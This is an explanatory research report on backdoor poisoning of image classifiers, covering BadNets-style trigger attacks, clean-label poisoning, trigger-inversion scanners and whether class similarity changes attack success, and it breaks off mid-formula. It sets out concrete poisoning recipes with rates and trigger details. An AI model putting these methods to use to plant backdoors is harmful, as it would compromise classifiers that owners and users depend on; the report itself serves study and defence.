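# How class similarity affects backdoor poisoning of image classifiers

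## What is a backdoor, and how does poisoned training data plant one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or stop sign. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from large collections of labelled pictures. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in such a network. The network classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular small pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering some of the pictures or labels that the network trains on.

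*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack, and its simplest version is now known by the paper's title. The best-known demonstration used a network that finds and reads US road signs in photographs taken from a car. The researchers added pictures of stop signs with a patch about the size of a Post-it note to the training data, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The patch was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. Depending on the patch, the trained networks read between 90 and 94 percent of patched stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of an untampered network's. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

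Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists other ways an attacker can plant a backdoor, including through ready-made networks that people download and reuse, and through training pictures that come from volunteers or the open web. The paper also distinguishes backdoors from two related attacks. An adversarial example is an alteration that an attacker computes for one picture, and it fools a network even if nobody has tampered with its training. Conventional poisoning lowers a network's overall accuracy, so the owner sees the damage in a routine test. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on such a test, because the test pictures do not contain the trigger.

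### Training, feature space and CIFAR-10

A neural network turns the pixel values of a picture into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on through a series of layers. The last step produces a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. What each layer computes depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters, of which a large network has millions. Training means searching for parameters that make the network's answers agree with the labels:

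$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training pictures, $y_i$ is its label and $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's answer gets further from the label. The training program feeds the network small batches of pictures and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It cannot check whether a label is correct, so if a picture of a frog is labeled "airplane", it adjusts the parameters to make "airplane" more likely for that picture.

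Just before its final decision, the network computes a list of numbers, which has 512 entries in the digit-reading network of Gu and colleagues. Treating those entries as coordinates makes each picture a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the feature space. In a well-trained network, pictures of one class gather in one region of this space, and the final step amounts to drawing boundaries between the regions. Cats and dogs share fur, four legs and similar faces, so their regions tend to lie closer to each other than either does to the region for trucks. Researchers can measure that closeness in several ways.

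Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that the UCI Machine Learning Repository dates to 2009. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Six classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Some pairs, especially cat and dog, are still easy to confuse at this resolution. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, reports 93.65 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18, a mid-sized network common in this research.

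### One attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label images "airplane" on demand. The attacker picks 5,000 of the 45,000 training images that show something else, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them "airplane". The white square is the trigger, and it covers 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. Airplane is the target class. The source class is the true class of an image that carries the trigger, such as frog for a stamped image of a frog. In this attack, all nine classes other than airplane are source classes. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, here 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10 percent. *BackdoorBench* uses rates from 0.1 percent, or 50 images, to 10 percent.

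The victim now trains a network on all 50,000 images in the usual way. Half of the 10,000 images labelled "airplane" are frogs, ships, cats and so on. These images don't share wings or a fuselage, but they all have a white square in the same corner, which images with other labels lack. Training can most easily reduce the loss on them by making the square count as strong evidence for "airplane". Gu and colleagues found signs of this inside their trained networks. In their digit network, some of the first-layer filters, which pick out simple local patterns, had specialised in detecting the trigger. In their road-sign network, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

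Two tests show what the attacker has achieved. The first runs the network on the 10,000 ordinary test images, and the share it gets right is its clean accuracy. For the second, the tester stamps the white square on the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes and counts how many the network calls airplanes. That share is the attack success rate, or ASR, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write as

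$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $T(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added and $y$ is its true class. The condition after the bar leaves out real airplanes, which the network would call airplanes with or without a backdoor.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports results for a BadNets attack at this poisoning rate, with airplane as the target and a PreAct-ResNet18 as the victim. The network classified 9,132 of the 10,000 ordinary test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 91.32 percent, and classified about 8,550 of the 9,000 stamped ones as airplanes, an ASR of 95.03 percent. Its clean accuracy was a little over two points below the unpoisoned figure from *BackdoorBench*, so an owner with no clean network to compare would have little reason to be suspicious.

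The attack can work with far fewer images. Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, 0.15 percent of the training set. It also works on classifiers simpler than deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used the same white square against three such classifiers, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. With poisoning rates of 5 to 20 percent, the ASR was at least 96 percent in every test. They also tried giving random wrong labels to unaltered images. Doing this to 20 percent of the digits lowered the accuracy of one classifier, logistic regression, by seven percentage points. Poisoning 20 percent with the square instead lowered its accuracy by a quarter of a point and produced an ASR of 98.8 percent. Random wrong labels contradict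 one another and weaken what the classifier learns about every class, whereas wrong labels that always come with the same square teach it to associate the square with the attacker's chosen label.

### Kinds of poisoning and kinds of backdoor

The attack on "airplane" is an example of relabelled poisoning, which many papers call dirty-label. The attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. The weakness of this method is that anyone who looks at a stamped frog labelled "airplane" can see that something is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that finding such images takes little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images by how badly each label fitted its picture. Of those 50,000 images, 100 were poisoned, and about 20 of the poisoned ones were among the 300 worst-fitting.

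In clean-label poisoning the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct, so the white square would go only on real airplanes. The simplest version hardly works. Turner and colleagues tried each of the ten classes as the target, stamping 1,250 of its 5,000 training images, and got an ASR above 50 percent for only one class. They attribute this to the network being able to recognise a real airplane from its shape, so that it learns to put little weight on the square. When they first distorted the images slightly to make the true class harder to recognise, 75 images were enough to pass 50 percent for half of the classes. Attacks have since become much more efficient, and *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a mean ASR of 93 percent over all ten CIFAR-10 targets with 20 poisoned images.

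Backdoors also differ in which classes they connect. An all-to-one backdoor, like the one above, sends every class to a single target. A source-specific backdoor sends only chosen source classes to the target, so the square might make the network label cats as dogs but still label ships as ships. A multi-target backdoor sends different source classes to different targets. Gu and colleagues built an extreme case on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where a single trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up in more than 99 percent of triggered images.

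### Why the choice of classes might matter

The rest of this report is about whether it matters which classes a backdoor connects. An attacker might want the classifier to label cats as dogs, or to label cats as trucks. One of these backdoors may be easier to plant, work more reliably, or be harder for a defender to find.

Most published success rates don't show how much the choice of classes matters, because researchers usually pick one target, very often the first class on the list, and report a single attack success rate for all the other classes together. An average over nine source classes can be high even if the attack works quite differently on one of them. Khan and Abusaqer fix the target at class 0 "for consistency". *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) states that success also depends on the choice of target class, yet most of its experiments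 use class 0 too. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored networks to find out which features of an attack matter most. They varied the poisoning rate and the trigger's size, position and colour, and found trigger size more influential than poisoning rate, but they did not set out to compare different choices of classes.

In the original paper, Gu and colleagues planted a separate backdoor on MNIST for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The attack did worst on the pair 1 to 5, where the network failed to give the attacker's answer on 0.09 percent of triggered images, about one in 1,100. With failure rates this low, any effect of class similarity would have been invisible. Detecting one takes a harder dataset, a weaker trigger or fewer poisoned images.

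There is a good argument that similar classes help the attacker. To succeed, the trigger has to move an image from its own class's region of feature space into the target class's region. Cats and dogs are close together in that space, so the white square might only need to shift a cat image slightly to have it classified as a dog. To have the cat classified as a truck, the square has to outweigh all the animal features in the image. If this argument is right, a backdoor between similar classes should need fewer poisoned images or a fainter trigger.

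It is just as reasonable to expect the opposite, that a backdoor between similar classes would be less reliable. This follows from Turner and colleagues' explanation of why naive clean-label poisoning fails. A network learns to rely on a trigger when the rest of the picture does not account for the label. If a stamped cat is labelled "truck", only the square could explain the label, whereas the fur and face would partly explain the label "dog". Similar classes also have fewer differences for the network to learn. It can therefore fit the false labels partly by separating cats from dogs less sharply, which leaves the square with less influence. The network would then also make more mistakes on ordinary cats and dogs.

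ASR also includes ordinary misclassifications into the target class. An unpoisoned network already mistakes some cats for dogs, so a cat-to-dog backdoor would have a slightly higher ASR than a cat-to-truck one even if the trigger had no effect.

Similarity between classes seems more clearly bad for a defender. A cat image labelled "dog" is harder to spot than one labelled "truck", both for a person checking labels and for a filter like the one Turner and colleagues built. There may also be a small pattern that makes even an unpoisoned network classify cats as dogs, which makes a planted pattern harder to recognise as an attack.

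## How do researchers measure class similarity and test its effect?

To test these arguments, researchers need to measure how similar two classes are. They can measure the distance between the classes in a network's feature space, count how often the network mistakes one for the other, or search for the smallest pattern that, when added to images of one class, makes the network label them as the other. These methods often rank the same pairs of classes differently, so whether similar classes are easier to attack can depend on the measure used.

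### Centroid distance

The simplest measure uses feature space. A researcher runs many images of one class through a trained network and averages their positions in that space. The result is a single point, the centroid of the class. The centroid distance between classes $a$ and $b$ is the straight-line distance between their centroids:

$$\mu_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,y_i = a} \phi(x_i), \qquad d(a,b) = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert_2$$

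Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the position of image $x_i$ in feature space, and $n_a$ is the number of images in class $a$. The L2 norm, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a network computed only two features, and the centroids were (4, 1) for cats, (5, 2) for dogs and (1, 7) for trucks. The distance from cats to dogs would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$, and from cats to trucks $\sqrt{3^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.7$. Researchers have used this measure in experiments with multi-target backdoors.

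Centroid distance is easy to compute but has several limits. It is the same in both directions, so researchers cannot use it to explain why a cat-to-dog backdoor might behave differently from a dog-to-cat one. Its scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every feature and halving the weights of the final layer would double every distance without changing any of the network's answers. Researchers can rank the pairs within one network, but they cannot compare raw distances between networks. Centroid distance also doesn't account for how widely each class spreads around its centroid. Two classes five units apart are easy to tell apart if each forms a tight cluster, but hard to tell apart if each spreads over ten units. Dividing the distance by the spread corrects for this and gives a measure of class separability.

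### Confusion rates

The confusion rate from class $a$ to class $b$ is the share of test images of class $a$ that a network labels $b$. If an unpoisoned network labels 80 of the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set "dog", the confusion rate from cat to dog is 8 percent. The rate from dog to cat may be different.

Confusion rates don't measure class similarity well when a network is accurate, because it makes too few mistakes. A PreAct-ResNet18 with the 93.65 percent accuracy that Wu and colleagues report makes 635 mistakes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, or about seven for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different classes. Cat and dog account for more than their share, so many other pairs have only a few mistakes or none. If a network labels three frogs "ship" and six frogs "truck", the difference could easily be due to chance. Confusion rates can pick out the most similar pairs,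 but they are of little use for ranking the rest. They also depend on unusual images, such as a blurred cat or a dog seen from behind, and may not reflect how close a typical cat is to being classified as a dog.

### Class distance and trigger inversion

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, proposed a measure that is closer to what a backdoor does. Their class distance from $a$ to $b$ is the size of the smallest alteration that makes a network label images of class $a$ as $b$:

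$$\lVert a \to b \rVert = \min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in a}\big[\lVert T(x) - x \rVert\big]$$

Here $T$ ranges over the alterations that produce the change of label. Tao and colleagues consider only alterations that apply the same pattern to every image, such as the white square in the last section. A small class distance means that some small pattern works like a trigger even if nobody has poisoned the network.

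Nobody can try every possible pattern, so researchers look for a small one by optimisation. This procedure is trigger inversion, and backdoor scanners use it too, to look for planted triggers. It works like training in reverse. The network's parameters stay fixed, and the program adjusts the picture:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, b\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \delta$$

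The pattern $\delta$ is a set of pixel values the same size as the image. The mask $m$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 that control where the pattern appears. A value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between mix the two. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network labels the altered image as $b$. The penalty $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the area that the pattern covers. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the loss.

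The search usually starts from a random mask and pattern, which rarely change any labels. At first the program mostly reduces the loss, until the pattern makes the network classify most of the images as class $b$. It can then shrink the mask, keeping the pattern only where the network responds to it.

To measure the distance from a source class to a target class, Tao and colleagues draw 100 random source-class images from a validation set, which is held back from training. They run a 1,000-epoch search for a pattern that flips 90 percent of those images to the target class. Because the result depends on the random starting point, they repeat the search three times and use the size of the smallest pattern as the class distance. A smaller pattern might exist, so the measured value is an upper limit.

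The distance measurements are fairly repeatable. Tao and colleagues measured all 90 CIFAR-10 distances in an unpoisoned ResNet20, a small standard network, using 100 random samples of 100 images each. The average distance was 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56. With 200 images per sample, the average rose to 61.31, presumably because a pattern must be slightly larger to work on more images. Distances are therefore comparable only if researchers use the same number of images per sample.

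The measured distances also depend on the search method. Tao and colleagues normally use a scanner called Neural Cleanse. When they switched to another scanner, ABS, the average distance in one network rose from 60.67 to 166.12, because ABS must either replace a pixel completely or leave it alone. Both scanners ranked the same four networks in the same order by average distance. This supports comparisons between networks, but the scanners may still rank the pairs of classes within a network differently.

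Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, describe an earlier search that adds a faint pattern $v$ to the whole image instead of covering part of it with a patch. For each ordered pair of classes, it looks for the pattern with the smallest L2 norm that makes the classifier assign at least a chosen share of the source images, such as 90 percent, to the target class. Two classes could be close on this measure and far apart on the patch measure, for example if they differ by a slight change of texture everywhere. Xiang and colleagues also point out that the search needs enough images per class, because with only a few it can find small patterns even for pairs that have no backdoor. They say the search takes several days on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 9,900 ordered pairs.

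### Where the measures disagree

The best-known example of a surprising class distance comes from a network that Tao and colleagues downloaded from a public repository. Its makers had trained it normally on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. To make this network label turtles as birds, the search needed a pattern of size 615, which is about 205 changed pixels, or a 14-by-14 square in a 224-by-224 image. Making it label dogs as cats took a pattern of size 1,058. Turtle to bird was therefore the shorter distance, although most people would say that a dog looks more like a cat than a turtle looks like a bird. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network relied too heavily on simple, low-level features of birds, which a small patch can imitate. After they retrained a network to enlarge its class distances, the order matched their intuition.

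This comparison covers a few pairs in one network, and the researchers used their own intuition as the standard of human judgement. Their CIFAR-10 measurements agree with intuition much better. Of all 90 ordered pairs in the unpoisoned ResNet20, cat to dog had the smallest distance, at 32. Classes that people would group together were also closer on average. Averaging the published values gives 48 for pairs of animals, 55 for pairs of vehicles and 64 for pairs of an animal and a vehicle. Individual pairs can still be surprising, as the following distances from Tao and colleagues show.

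| Classes | Distance from first to second | Distance from second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 32 | 38 |
| Frog, bird | 33 | 51 |
| Ship, airplane | 33 | 41 |
| Airplane, bird | 35 | 50 |
| Deer, horse | 50 | 52 |
| Cat, truck | 55 | 65 |
| Automobile, truck | 57 | 61 |
| Automobile, deer | 92 | 61 |

Automobiles and trucks are probably the most similar vehicles in CIFAR-10, yet turning an automobile into a truck takes about as large a pattern as turning a cat into a truck. Frogs are closer to birds than to any other animal. The distance between two classes depends a lot on direction for some pairs and hardly at all for others. Some classes are also harder to turn into other classes, whatever the target. The average distance from automobile to the other nine classes is 78, compared with 45 from airplane.

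The measures can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a network has only one feature, with cats centred on 0 and dogs centred on 10, and answers "dog" for any value above 3. The centroid distance is 10 in both directions, but a typical cat has to move only 3 units to be classified as a dog, whereas a typical dog has to move 7 units to be classified as a cat. The confusion rate depends on how many cats lie above 3, which could be none if the cats cluster tightly around 0. In a real network, class distance can differ from all of these because it counts changes to pixels, and changing a few well-chosen pixels can move an image a long way in feature space.

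Researchers studying poisoning should take all these measurements in an unpoisoned network. Tao and colleagues observe that poisoning works by bringing the source and target classes close together, so that only the small trigger separates them. The two classes would therefore be close after a successful attack, but this would be a result of the attack and could not explain why it succeeded.

### A full test on CIFAR-10

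The most direct test of whether similarity matters would be to plant a separate backdoor for each of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and compare the results. For the pair cat to dog, the experimenter would use relabelled poisoning on some of the cat images and measure the ASR on the 1,000 cat test images alone. They would repeat this for cat to truck, truck to cat and every other pair, keeping the trigger, its position, the network architecture, the training procedure and the number of poisoned images the same.

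The network's starting parameters, the order in which it sees the images, and the choice of which cats to poison are all random, so a single run per pair could make one pair look easier to attack than another by luck. Repeating every pair with, say, five random seeds would show how much the ASR varies when the classes stay the same, and only differences larger than this would count as effects of the classes.

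Experimenters need to choose the poisoning rate carefully. If it is high, the attack succeeds almost every time and the differences between pairs disappear, as they did when Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of digits. If it is too low, every attack fails. The useful range can be narrow. With 1 percent of the images poisoned, Abad and colleagues found that widening the trigger from 6 to 8 percent of the image's width raised the ASR on one network from 40 percent to more than 90 percent. An experimenter would therefore want to test several poisoning rates, and could report how many poisoned images each pair needs to reach an ASR of 50 percent. Testing 90 pairs at four rates, with five seeds each, would mean training 1,800 networks.

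Testing all 90 pairs also makes it possible to separate the effect of similarity from the effects of the individual classes. Some targets may be easy to reach from anywhere, and some source classes may be hard to leave. A simple statistical model could estimate each effect:

$$\log\frac{p_{st}}{1-p_{st}} = \alpha_s + \beta_t + \gamma\, d_{st} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $p_{st}$ is the success rate from source $s$ to target $t$, and $d_{st}$ is the distance between them under the chosen measure. The term $\alpha_s$ captures how easily images leave the source class, $\beta_t$ captures how easily they enter the target class, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder. A negative $\gamma$ means that backdoors succeed less often between distant classes, so similarity helps the attacker; a positive $\gamma$ means the opposite. Fitting the model once for each distance measure would show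 which one best predicts success.

Besides ASR, the experimenter should report clean accuracy separately for the source and target classes. A backdoor from cat to dog may make the network worse at recognising ordinary cats. Cats are one-tenth of the test images, so a drop of five percentage points in accuracy on cats would lower overall accuracy by only half a point.

### What most experiments do instead

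Few published experiments look like this, and researchers still often use label 0 as the only target. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against 11 attacks with label 0 as the target, and poisoned 5 percent of the training images for most of them. Fixing the target is reasonable for comparing defences because it keeps the conditions the same for each one, but it provides very little information about class similarity. In CIFAR-10, label 0 is airplane, so this choice covers only 9 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes. None of the nine connects two animals, so the closest pair, cat and dog, is never tested.

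Other researchers vary the classes but choose them arbitrarily. Xiang and colleagues built 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers to test their detector, each with one, three or nine source classes, and describe their choice of source and target classes as arbitrary. They grouped the attacks by trigger type and number of source classes, and the average ASRs of the six groups ranged from 91.1 to 96.6 percent. A detector needs to be tested on strong attacks, but ASRs this high leave little room for attacks to work better on one pair of classes than another. Arbitrary choices also don't guarantee a good mix of similar and dissimilar pairs.

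Researchers also pay little attention to the choice of classes when they compare experiments. Abad and colleagues compared the settings of 19 earlier attack papers in a table that lists the poisoning rate and the trigger's size, location and colour, but not the source or target class.

### How much the test settings matter

Comparing two class pairs is only meaningful if all other settings are the same, because those settings can change the result enormously. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with four attacks on CIFAR-10. Two were backdoor attacks: the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, and a hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned training images do not visibly contain the trigger. The other two were triggerless attacks, which alter training images so that the network misclassifies one particular picture,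 without adding anything to that picture. The researchers first reproduced each attack under conditions close to those of its original paper, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each main test, picking the classes and images at random each time.

Under roughly the original conditions, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded in 86 of 100 trials. It succeeded in only 1 of 100 when the researchers followed the standard practice of normalising pixel values and adding random flips and crops to the training images. The hidden-trigger attack dropped from 69 successes to 18 when they replaced the original network with a ResNet-18, a more widely used design. Its success rate also rose with trigger size, from 20 percent with a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels to 33 percent with 5 by 5 and 69 percent with 8 by 8. These differences are so large that comparing a cat-to-dog result from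 one paper with a cat-to-truck result from another would be close to meaningless.

The poisoning rate alone does not describe an attack's strength. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1 percent while varying the size of the training set. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded in about 6 percent of trials with 5 poisoned images among 500, and in 92 percent with 500 among 50,000. The other attacks did not follow this pattern, and one of the triggerless attacks became much less successful as the dataset grew. An experiment on class similarity should therefore report the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset as well as the poisoning rate.

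Schwarzschild and colleagues also concluded that success rates are "highly class pair dependent", but their results give only modest support for this. They took two class pairs from the original papers on the triggerless attacks and compared each with the average over randomly chosen pairs. An attack that made the network classify an airplane as a frog succeeded in 80 percent of trials, compared with 92 percent for random pairs. One that made it classify a frog as a ship succeeded in 83 percent, compared with 88 percent. With 100 trials each, the standard error of either difference is about five percentage points, so the 12-point gap is probably real, but the 5-point gap could easily be chance. Neither attack was a backdoor, and two pairs are too few to reveal any pattern related to similarity. The result is a good reason to choose classes at random, as their benchmark does, but random choice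 averages out the differences between pairs instead of measuring them.

Running time helps explain why nobody routinely runs the full design. In an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report that 100 trials that trained networks from scratch took 455 hours on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. At that pace, 1,800 trials run one after another would take about 8,200 hours, or most of a year. Faster hardware and shorter training would reduce this a lot. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks, partly by starting from pretrained ones and leaving most of their layers unchanged. But this shortcut can affect the attack itself. When they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older network, the ASR was close to zero.

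### Correcting for ordinary mistakes

Attack success rate (ASR) also counts ordinary mistakes, so it overstates a backdoor's effectiveness more when the classes are similar. Researchers can correct for this by also testing an unpoisoned network.

Take two pairs of classes, with made-up numbers. In each case the experimenter tests 1,000 triggered images on the poisoned network, and 150 of them reach the target class. The ASR is 15 percent for both pairs, so the two backdoors look equally strong. Now the experimenter runs the same triggered images through an unpoisoned network. For the first pair, which is easy to confuse, 100 of the 1,000 already reach the target. For the second pair, only 5 do. The poisoning therefore accounts for 50 additional images in the first case and 145 in the second. Dividing by the number of images that did not already reach the target gives a corrected rate:

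$$\text{corrected ASR} = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

where $A$ is the ASR on the poisoned network and $B$ is the share that reaches the target on the unpoisoned one. For the confusable pair this is 50/900, or 5.6 percent. For the other pair it is 145/995, or 14.6 percent. Two backdoors that seemed equal now differ by a factor of about two and a half.

The correction matters most when the attack is weak. If a strong attack sent 950 of the 1,000 images to the target in both cases, the corrected rates would be 94.4 and 95.0 percent, and the confusable pair would hardly look different. Experiments on class similarity need weak attacks, because strong ones succeed on every pair, and with weak attacks the error is large enough to distort the measured effect of similarity.

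Researchers should test the unpoisoned network on images with the trigger, because the trigger could change the network's prediction without any poisoning. For example, a patch can cover part of an animal's face or happen to resemble something in the target class. Testing only on plain images would miss this effect.

Running source images without the trigger through the poisoned network is also useful. Suppose the poisoned network in the confusable case labels 130 of 1,000 ordinary cats "dog", up from about 100 before the attack. Then about 30 of the 50 additional images in the example do not depend on the trigger, because the false labels have made the network worse at telling cats from dogs in general. The trigger accounts for only about 20. An attacker who wanted the network to mislabel cats only when the trigger is present would have achieved very little, although the ASR would still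 be 15 percent.

The definition of ASR can introduce a similar error. Xu and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, exclude test images that belong to the target class. Abad and colleagues' formula has no such exclusion and averages over a test set in which every image carries the trigger. Their failed attacks have an ASR of around 10 percent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and around 0 percent on TinyImageNet, which has 200. These rates would be expected if the network correctly recognised images of the target class and the formula counted them as successes. An ASR of 10 percent on CIFAR-10 could therefore mean that a backdoor works on some images, or that it does not work at all.

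## What does theory predict about well-separated classes?

In theory, similar classes can either help or hinder an attacker. A small worked example shows that the effect depends largely on whether the attacker has taught the classifier a trigger or is exploiting an existing boundary between classes.

### A toy model

The following illustrative model is far simpler than any real image classifier. Each image has two features. The first separates the classes, averaging $-m$ for the source class and $+m$ for the target class, so the centroids are $2m$ apart. The second is 0 for every ordinary image, and the trigger raises it to $t$. The classifier's score is the sum of the two features weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, and it outputs "target" if the score is above 0.

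The attacker uses relabelled poisoning. Suppose training finds the smallest weights that give the average source image a score of $-1$, and give both the average target image and the average triggered source image a score of $+1$:

$$-m w_1 = -1, \qquad m w_1 = 1, \qquad -m w_1 + t w_2 = 1$$

The solution is $w_1 = 1/m$ and $w_2 = 2/t$, so the weight on the trigger does not depend on $m$. With $m = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, the weights are 1 and 4. If the classes are ten times further apart, $w_1$ falls to 0.1 but $w_2$ is still 4. In both cases, the average source image scores $-1$ and the trigger adds 2, so a distant target class is no harder to reach than a near one.

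Real images vary, so let the first feature follow a normal distribution around its class average, with standard deviation $s$. A triggered source image whose first feature is $-m + sz$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, has the score

$$\frac{-m + sz}{m} + 2 = 1 + \frac{sz}{m}$$

This is positive when $z > -m/s$. The ASR is therefore $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The ASR is 84 percent when $m = s$ and 98 percent when $m = 2s$, so a trigger that the classifier has learned works better when the classes are better separated. Correcting for ordinary mistakes increases this difference. When $m = s$, the classifier already labels 16 percent of untriggered source images as the target class, and the corrected ASR is 81 percent. When $m = 2s$, the corrected ASR is still 98 percent.

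An unpoisoned classifier gives the second feature no weight, so the trigger has no effect on it. An attacker can change its answer only by pushing images along the first feature, and the average source image must move a distance of $m$ to reach the boundary. A push of $2s$ flips 84 percent of source images when $m = s$, 50 percent when $m = 2s$ and 16 percent when $m = 3s$, so this attack is easier when the classes are closer. Natural triggers, which are small patterns that flip one class to another in an unpoisoned model, exploit this kind of weakness, and class distance measures it.

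The toy model also reproduces the failure of naive clean-label poisoning. If the attacker adds the trigger only to real target images, the third condition becomes $m w_1 + t w_2 = 1$. The first feature already satisfies this condition, so $w_2 = 0$, as Turner and colleagues' explanation predicts.

The model leaves out a lot. It fits the poisoned images exactly, however few there are, so the poisoning rate has no effect in the model. Its trigger is unrelated to the classes, which may not be true of a real patch. Its features are fixed, whereas a deep network learns its features from the poisoned data and may draw the source and target classes together in the process. The model also has only two classes, so it cannot show a triggered image being classified into a third class.

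### Theories of backdoors

The toy attack works because ordinary images never use the second feature. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a general condition. They consider a learner that has a fixed family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and picks one that fits every training example. They assume that some classifier in the family labels all ordinary images correctly, and that the trigger does not change an image's true class.

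Manoj and Blum's central quantity is memorisation capacity, which counts how many separate sets of unusual inputs the family of classifiers can label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of source images with a trigger added. They prove that a backdoor exists if the capacity for such sets is at least one, and that none can meet their definition of success if it is zero. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ different triggers at once. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results with the same condition.

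For linear classifiers on inputs with $d$ features, the capacity is at least $d - k$ when ordinary inputs occupy only a $k$-dimensional part of the space. The toy model has $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, which leaves room for one trigger. In another example, ordinary inputs fill the whole space, and the capacity of linear classifiers is zero because any change to the boundary would mislabel some of them. Both results depend on whether the ordinary data leave some directions unused, not on the distance between the classes.

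Distance does matter in two of their other theorems. The first concerns an attacker who knows nothing about the data and picks a trigger direction at random. A number of features proportional to $1/\gamma^2$ is enough for this attack to work, where the margin $\gamma$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest ordinary input. Doubling the margin cuts that number to a quarter, so wider separation helps this attacker.

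The second theorem favours the defender. It concerns a learner that requires every training example to score at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary and limits the size of the weights to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin of the clean data. To fit both the original and the triggered version of a source image, the learner would need the trigger to change the score by at least 2, but a trigger no larger than the margin can change it by at most 1. The learner therefore cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, and this failure reveals that something is wrong. In this setting, a wider margin rules out larger triggers, but the learner has to know the margin to set the limit, and ordinary training of deep networks imposes no such limit.

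Memorisation capacity shows whether a backdoor is possible, but not how well a particular trigger works. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived limits on the error instead. In their two-class model, the attacker picks training examples at random from both classes, adds the same trigger to each and gives them all the target label. An attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the poisoned classifier's errors on ordinary and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as a clean classifier's error on ordinary inputs. For a poisoning rate $\rho$ and a trigger of size $t$, the error on triggered inputs satisfies

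$$r_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poi}}}{\rho} + C\left[\frac{h(t/4)}{\rho}\right]^{a}$$

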